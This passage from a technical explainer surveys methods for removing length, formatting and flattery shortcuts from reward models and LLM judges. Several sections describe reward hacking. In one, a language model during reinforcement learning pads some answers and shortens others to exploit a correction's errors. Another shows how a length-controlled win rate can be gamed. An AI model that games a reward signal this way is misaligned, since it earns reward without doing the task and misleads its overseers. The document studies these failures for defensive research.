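The regression can't distinguish answers that lose because they are short from short answers that lose for another reason. A developer could exploit this by cutting bad answers down to a few characters and leaving good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, a win rate of 3.7% became a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's overall strength first, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

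Local regression can also correct a language-model judge. Huang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's AlpacaEval judgments and found that the corrected results agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as the length-controlled win rate did. Developers can extend Dubois and colleagues' regression to other shortcuts, such as lists, by adding a term for each one.

### When is subtraction enough?

Subtraction works well if the shortcut adds a predictable amount to the score and the scorer still judges content. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to any response with bold text. A developer could take 500 such responses, remove only the bold markers, and measure how much each reward falls. If the fall is always close to 0.3, subtracting 0.3 from the reward of every response with bold text solves the problem. This works even if good responses use bold text more often, because the developer measured the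 bonus on identical content. Similarly, comparing texts with padded copies would reveal the 0.94 in the worked example, and subtracting 0.94S would leave C.

Subtraction fails if the scorer used the shortcut instead of judging quality. Suppose an essay grader scores essays under 400 words from 2 to 4 based on their argument, but gives every longer essay a 5. If the short essays average 3, subtracting the average for each length changes their scores to between −1 and 1, and every long essay gets 0. The corrected scores no longer favor long essays, but they are still the same for good long essays and bad ones. Retraining could fix this if the human marks do distinguish them, because the encoder would have to find other evidence of quality once length stopped helping.

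### Erasing a direction from the representation

A developer who can access the internal representation h can try to remove the feature before the scoring head uses it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, removes the direction in h that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. RLACE, from 2022, is closer to adversarial training. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* describes it as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the feature and a linear transformation optimized to prevent this. Unlike the encoder in adversarial training, the transformation can remove only a limited number of directions.

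*LEACE* (2023) replaces this repeated training with a formula. For a single feature s, let ŝ be the best linear prediction of s from h. The edited representation is

h′ = h − Cov(h, s) · (ŝ − average of ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

This subtracts from each number in h the part that varies linearly with the prediction. It makes the smallest average squared change to h of any linear edit that leaves h′ uncorrelated with the feature. The developer needs s to fit the formula but not to score new texts.

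For a yes-or-no feature, such as the presence of bold text, the edit makes the average representation the same with and without the feature. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if these averages are equal. For a numerical feature such as length, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error. Both guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to fit the formula.

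The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose one number in h is 0 for every short text, 2 for half of the long texts and −2 for the other half. It averages 0 for both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but its square is 0 for short texts and 4 for long ones. Later layers of a network could compute something similar, so the score may still depend on a feature that was erased at an early layer.

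LEACE does less damage than INLP. In a test of erasing parts of speech from BERT's representations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and completely hid the information from a linear classifier, while INLP removed 360 without fully hiding it. In a separate test with gender, RLACE came close to hiding the feature, but LEACE was about 100 times faster.

The gender test used a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. The gap measures the difference in how often the classifier correctly predicted each profession for the men and women who held it.

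| Version | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier restored about two-thirds of the gap that had disappeared. The classifier had no linear access to gender across the whole data set, but it could still use gender differences among people in the same profession.

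LEACE also removes any part of quality that varies with the feature. In the worked example, if h contains C and S, the formula turns them into C − 0.6S and zero. He and colleagues developed a variant, TC-LEACE, that makes the averages equal only among examples with the same label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about chest tubes within each diagnosis as LEACE did. For a quality scorer, the same approach would erase length among texts with the same human rating, so errors in the ratings would cause the same problems as they do for a conditional adversary.

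### Switching off features with SteerRM

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use a sparse autoencoder to separate formatting from content. This is a network that rewrites a representation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the representation from the list. One feature in their study responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. The method has four steps:

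1. Have a language model write 500 responses with Markdown, and make a plain copy of each by removing only the markup.
2. Measure how much each feature's average activity differs between the two versions.
3. Choose the 10 features whose activity rises strongly and consistently with Markdown. The selection score divides the average difference by its variance, after rescaling both.
4. When the reward model scores a response, set those features to zero and pass the reconstructed representation on to the next layer.

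The reward model's weights don't change. Sun and colleagues tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. These are average accuracies on RM-Bench, calculated from the published results:

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference in activations | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to 30. It targets only Markdown, so some of the remaining gap probably comes from length. On a reward model based on Gemma, it raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%. It also worked against a bias toward politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

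The last row of the table shows a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain responses at each layer. It ruined the reward models. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, but the simpler edit was a weak alternative because it subtracts the same amount from every response, including those with no Markdown to remove. LEACE would be a better comparison, since it changes each representation according to how strongly it indicates the feature.

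Features chosen on one reward model can also damage another. When Sun and colleagues applied features from a Skywork model to a model called Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell by about 10 points and Easy accuracy by almost 38. With features chosen on Tulu itself, Normal and Easy accuracy fell by only 0.2 and 5.5 points.

### Editing neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons without a sparse autoencoder. Its method, CIRM, targets length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It calculates the Spearman correlation between each neuron's activity and each of these features over 500 examples from RewardBench. It selects the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations and sets each one's activity to its median, so that it no longer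 varies between responses. An automatic search chooses how many neurons to edit for each feature.

CIRM edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Easy accuracy changed by about half a point for both. CIRM avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, as the paper emphasizes, but largely because it changes little. The median edit also cannot distinguish a neuron that tracks length from one that tracks the quality of longer answers.

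### How do corrections compare with retraining?

Correcting a scorer after training usually takes far fewer resources than adversarial training, which needs a full training run. SteerRM needs only 500 response pairs and an existing sparse autoencoder, although few model families have a public one. Its edit adds computation every time the reward model runs, which adversarial training does not.

SteerRM can give results similar to those of patterning, the reweighting method in *Patterning in Practice*, with far less computation. On Tulu, SteerRM changed Easy accuracy by −5.5 points, Hard by +10.3 and the overall average by +1.6. Patterning with its detailed target produced almost the same changes on a Gemma reward model. But Tulu had an unusually strong style bias to begin with, and SteerRM's gain on Hard pairs was smaller for the other five models.

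Adversarial training can narrow the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy more than correction after training. With a strong penalty, DIR had a gap of about 10 points, compared with 27 for SteerRM on a Skywork reward model of the same size. DIR's average accuracy was about a point lower. This version of DIR also targeted a different feature, hiding length, whereas SteerRM suppressed Markdown.

Corrections made after training are easy to reverse. A developer can subtract half the estimated effect for one task and none for another without training a second scorer. Being easy to reverse is a disadvantage if the scorer has to keep a feature such as gender private, because anyone with the original weights can leave out the correction.

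Some corrections handle nonlinear dependence better than others. Local regression can fit a curved relationship between a shortcut feature and the average score, but it can't remove a shortcut whose effect depends on the content. LEACE removes only linear relationships. An adversary with several layers can detect both curved relationships and content-dependent effects, though it may fail to remove them.

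Regression is the most convenient way to correct for several features at once, because each feature is another term. LEACE can also erase several features in one calculation. CIRM handled five, but its effects were too small to show that the edits work well together. Adding a second classifier to DIR weakened its protection against flattery in one experiment.

### Training a language model on corrected scores

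A correction faces a harder test if developers use the scores to train a language model. The neuron study examined this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FsfairX scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval.

| Scores used for training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
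|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 |
| Uncorrected | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Fixed penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Local regression | 47.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
| CIRM | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

Both length corrections, the fixed penalty and local regression, stopped responses from getting longer and raised the length-controlled win rate by 5 to 6 points. The fixed penalty did at least as well as local regression, so a more careful estimate of the bias doesn't always lead to a better language model. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues found a larger gain from local regression, about 9.5 points for the same language model.

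These experiments were a mild test, because the reward model scored a fixed set of responses once. During reinforcement learning, the language model keeps producing new responses, which may be longer than any in the data used for the correction. It can also learn to exploit errors in the correction. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score per 100 words on history questions and nothing on arithmetic questions, and the two kinds are equally common and similar in length. Local regression would subtract about 0.1 per 100 words from both. The language model could then gain reward by padding its history answers and shortening its arithmetic answers.

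A developer could fit a separate correction for each subject and refit it as the responses change. An adversary trained on the same data might learn the difference between subjects on its own, but it too would need retraining if the language model began writing in ways the data didn't cover.

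## What about shortcuts that nobody has listed?

Adversarial training can remove an unlisted shortcut only by luck, because someone has to name and measure a feature before an adversary can learn to predict it. Several other defences need no list, but each assumes something about how shortcuts differ from quality. Few experiments have tested these defences on shortcuts that were really unknown. It is probably more useful to search a finished scorer for new shortcuts and add them to the list.

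### Why the data alone can't reveal a shortcut

Suppose every good essay in a collection is long and cites sources, while every bad one is short and cites nothing. An automatic scorer could fit the marks perfectly using either feature. The examiners may have cared about citations, and the essays that had them happened to be longer, or they may have cared about thorough discussion, which takes space, and the thorough students happened to cite sources. The essays and marks are the same in both cases, so no training method can use them to determine which feature to drop.

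Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, cites a general form of this result, in which two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will keep predicting the label. A defence without a list of shortcuts therefore needs information beyond the training data. Patterning, for example, uses a benchmark that exposes the problem.

### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

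Training a scorer to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another. Suppose length and the number of bullet points each have a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings, and 0.5 with each other. With all variables on the same scale, the best linear scorer gives each feature a weight of 0.27. If the scorer has to ignore length, the weight on bullet points rises to 0.40, because they now also stand in for length.

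An ordinary adversary instead makes the score uncorrelated with length. The best scorer is then 0.27 · bullet points − 0.13 · length. The weight on bullet points is unchanged, so a writer who adds them without adding words gains as much as before.

Hiding one shortcut can cause new errors even if the other weights stay the same. In Alavi's linear model, each feature pushes the decision toward the right or the wrong answer by a fixed amount. Suppose quality counts for 1.0, length for 1.5 and bold text for 1.2. A good response that is long but has no bold text gets 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and the scorer correctly accepts it. When length is hidden, the total falls to −0.2 and the scorer rejects the response, because length no longer offsets the penalty for having no bold text.

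Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that image classifiers trained to rely less on one shortcut relied more on another.

In the clearest experiment with a reward model, *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four training runs for each penalty.

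| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, and flattery didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. Part of the fall in accuracy may also have come from shorter responses leaving less room to work out an answer.

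The reward model didn't change in this experiment, but the language model found another way to earn reward. Such displacement is hard to detect by testing the scorer on a fixed set of responses. For example, a length penalty might remove padding from a language model that pads its answers, but remove useful warnings from one that hedges a lot. The scorer's test results would be the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a displaced bias or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

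They recommend using the corrected scorer to train at least two language models, or to select among their responses, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out displacement.

Their own tests also show how a fixed test can mislead. On AlpacaEval, local regression lowered the average correlation between reward and length, measured with all prompts pooled, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter ones. This supports the earlier explanation of why local regression overcorrects.

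Removing a bias from the training data can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one right, where the right answer was about 170 or 480 words long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid a preference for long responses, chose the right answer less often when it was long. There was no version trained without that selection to compare them with, so the selection may not be the cause.

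Reducing one bias doesn't always strengthen another. *Judging the Judges* measured how prompts designed to reduce one bias in language-model judges affected their other biases. Swapping the order of the responses changed style bias by at most 0.06 and length bias by at most 0.16, in no consistent direction.

No published experiment appears to track unlisted shortcuts in a scorer trained against an adversary. DIR comes closest, since adding a length classifier weakened its protection against flattery, but both features were on the list.

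### Compression, ensembles and averaged weights

InfoRM, a reward model from 2024, is based on the information bottleneck. Training limits how much information the internal representation keeps about a response, while rewarding information that helps predict which response people prefer:

loss = information kept about the input − w · information about the preferred response

Compression can keep a shortcut, even though the hope is that irrelevant details will go first, because a shortcut helps predict the preferred response and can take very little information to store. In the earlier example, the longer response won 70% of the pairs. Storing which response is longer takes up to 0.69 nats and supplies 0.08 nats about the winner. With w = 10, the benefit is 0.82, which exceeds 0.69, so the representation keeps length. An equally simple sign of quality that picks the winner only 65% of the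 time supplies 0.046 nats. Its benefit is 0.46, which is less than 0.69, so the representation drops it. Li and colleagues, who developed the rival method DIR, argue more generally that compression can't guarantee the removal of a bias that the objective doesn't refer to.

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and takes the average or lowest score. This helps if the models make different errors, because when one overrates a response, the others are unlikely to. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

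Models trained on the same preference pairs tend to share their shortcuts. In the formula from Moya and colleagues, the weight on length depends on averages over the data, not on the random start of training. If five reward models add 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15 to the score of a longer response, the average bonus is still 0.13 and the smallest is 0.12. Because the models agree, a penalty for disagreement would do almost nothing to remove this bonus. Training each model on preferences from different people would help more, provided those people have different biases.

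Weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. If the models differ only in a linear scoring head, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, so a shared preference for length remains. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), InfoRM, RRM and a weight-averaged model called WARM all favored responses containing the keyword "AI", and WARM did so in 96.8% of comparisons.

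These methods may still reduce random errors that nobody has identified. But they can't target and remove one unwanted feature, as *One Bias After Another* notes about ensembles. An adversary gives the developer much more control over a known feature such as length.

### Learning from a deliberately biased model

Another approach, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020 for image classifiers, trains two models together. The first has a loss that favors whatever is easiest to learn, so it should pick up the shortcuts. The second gives more weight to the examples that the first gets wrong:

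weight = loss of biased model / (loss of biased model + loss of second model)

For preference pairs, suppose the biased model gives the longer response a 90% chance of winning, and the second model gives the actual winner 60%. If the longer response won, the pair's weight is 0.105/(0.105 + 0.511) = 0.17. If the shorter one won, the weight is 2.303/(2.303 + 0.511) = 0.82. The second model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the shorter response won, even though nobody listed length as a shortcut.

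The method assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than quality. If a simple sign of real quality is just as easy to learn, the second model will learn to undervalue it. The method also tends to give mislabelled pairs large weights, because the biased model often fails on them.

A similar reweighting method in Mendelson and Belinkov's study worked well against the simple shortcut of word overlap, but the researchers had a test set for that shortcut. Alavi points out that methods that reweight difficult examples often need labels for the shortcut in the training or validation data. A developer without such labels has little basis for deciding how strongly to reweight.

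### Recovering quality from several raters

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, offer a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require a list of shortcuts. It relies on differences between raters. Suppose Ana rewards accuracy, clarity and length, while Ben rewards accuracy, clarity and bold text. Accuracy and clarity are the shared factors. Ng and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among raters, one can recover a representation that contains all the information in the shared factors and nothing else.

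For the shared factors to be the right ones, these conditions must hold:

- Every rater takes every real part of quality into account. If Ben ignored clarity, it would drop out.
- No shortcut influences every rater. If they all favored longer responses, length would count as quality.
- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of the underlying factors, plus independent noise.
- The texts vary in all of the factors, and the raters' weights differ enough to tell the factors apart.

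The hardest condition to accept is that no shortcut influences every rater, since many raters prefer longer responses. A developer would also have to keep each rater's scores separate, because pooling them would hide the differences that the proof depends on.

Ng and colleagues didn't test this version on any data. Their experiments use a related method, CARD, which needs a label for the shortcut. CARD learns a representation with one part that is independent of the shortcut and another that isn't, then trains the reward model on the independent part. Like requiring marginal independence, this can discard information about quality.

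CARD was tested on factual questions. The phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied the better response in the training data, but how often it did so varied in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. On shoe reviews, where mentions of color or size predicted the sentiment, the lowest accuracy was 60% for CARD and 31% for the ordinary model.

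A reward model trained on both parts of the representation reached 55% on the shoe reviews. So most of the improvement over 31% came from something other than leaving out the shortcut, perhaps the new representation itself. Leaving out the shortcut did lower a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Researchers have usually found shortcuts by suspecting one and testing for it. *One Bias After Another* found two new ones this way. Reward models were sensitive to the order of answers and to how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. Since 2025, several groups have tried to automate the search.

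In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them repeatedly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favored responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To check an explanation, another model adds the suggested behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the reward rises in the first case and falls in the second. The explainer then learns from which explanations passed. After training, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both checks across three reward models, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o.

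*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for unlisted biases in language-model judges. It starts with seven known biases, studies the judge's explanations of its own mistakes, and has a stronger model suggest further biases. It accepts a suggested bias if adding the favored trait to wrong answers raises the judge's error rate on a separate test set. This produced 14 to 48 biases for each of seven judges, including a preference for new or unusual information.

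Those counts are probably too high. Any increase in the error rate counted as a bias, so a trait with no effect could be included by chance. The judge with 48 biases was wrong 48.6% of the time before the edits, which is close to guessing. The average increase of 6.9 points across all the judges is better evidence that the search found real weaknesses.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the preference data instead of in a scorer. In RewardBench 2, it found links between the preferred response and countable features such as length, list items and formatting marks. It also found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the label in the safety section. These refusals may be a real sign of quality, since refusing a dangerous request is often correct. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features passed. The paper notes that the data may contain no surface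 shortcut, or that the program may be unable to describe the one they contain.

### Giving a discovered feature to an adversary

A search usually ends with a description in words, such as "redundant spacing". To use it in adversarial training, a developer could follow these steps:

1. Check with edited responses that the scorer rewards the feature when quality stays the same.
2. Write a program that measures it, or have a language model label it and check a sample by hand.
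3. Label every training pair. DIR, for example, needs to know only which response has more of the feature.
4. Add an adversary for the feature and train the scorer again.
5. Search the new scorer, and any language model trained with it, for other shortcuts.

Random labelling errors make this harder but don't change the goal. If 20% of the labels for an evenly split feature are wrong, a representation that reveals the feature perfectly carries only 0.19 nats about the labels instead of 0.69. The developer may need a larger λ, but removing all information about the noisy labels would still remove all information about the feature. Systematic errors are worse. If a language model labels every confident answer as flattery, adversarial training will penalize justified confidence too.

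Developers can fix some of the shortcuts they discover without an adversary. For example, a program can delete redundant spaces before the scorer sees the text. A scorer that rewards made-up content is misjudging quality rather than responding to a harmless surface feature, so it needs better training examples. Developers can also reduce weaknesses they haven't identified by training the scorer on outputs it overrates.

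He and colleagues have completed most of this cycle, using edited data instead of an adversary. They add a suspected bias to the worse response in existing pairs, check that the other response is still better, and train the reward model on the result. They report that this made the reward model harder to exploit while largely preserving its general accuracy. Someone still had to decide which of the discovered behaviors were unrelated to quality.
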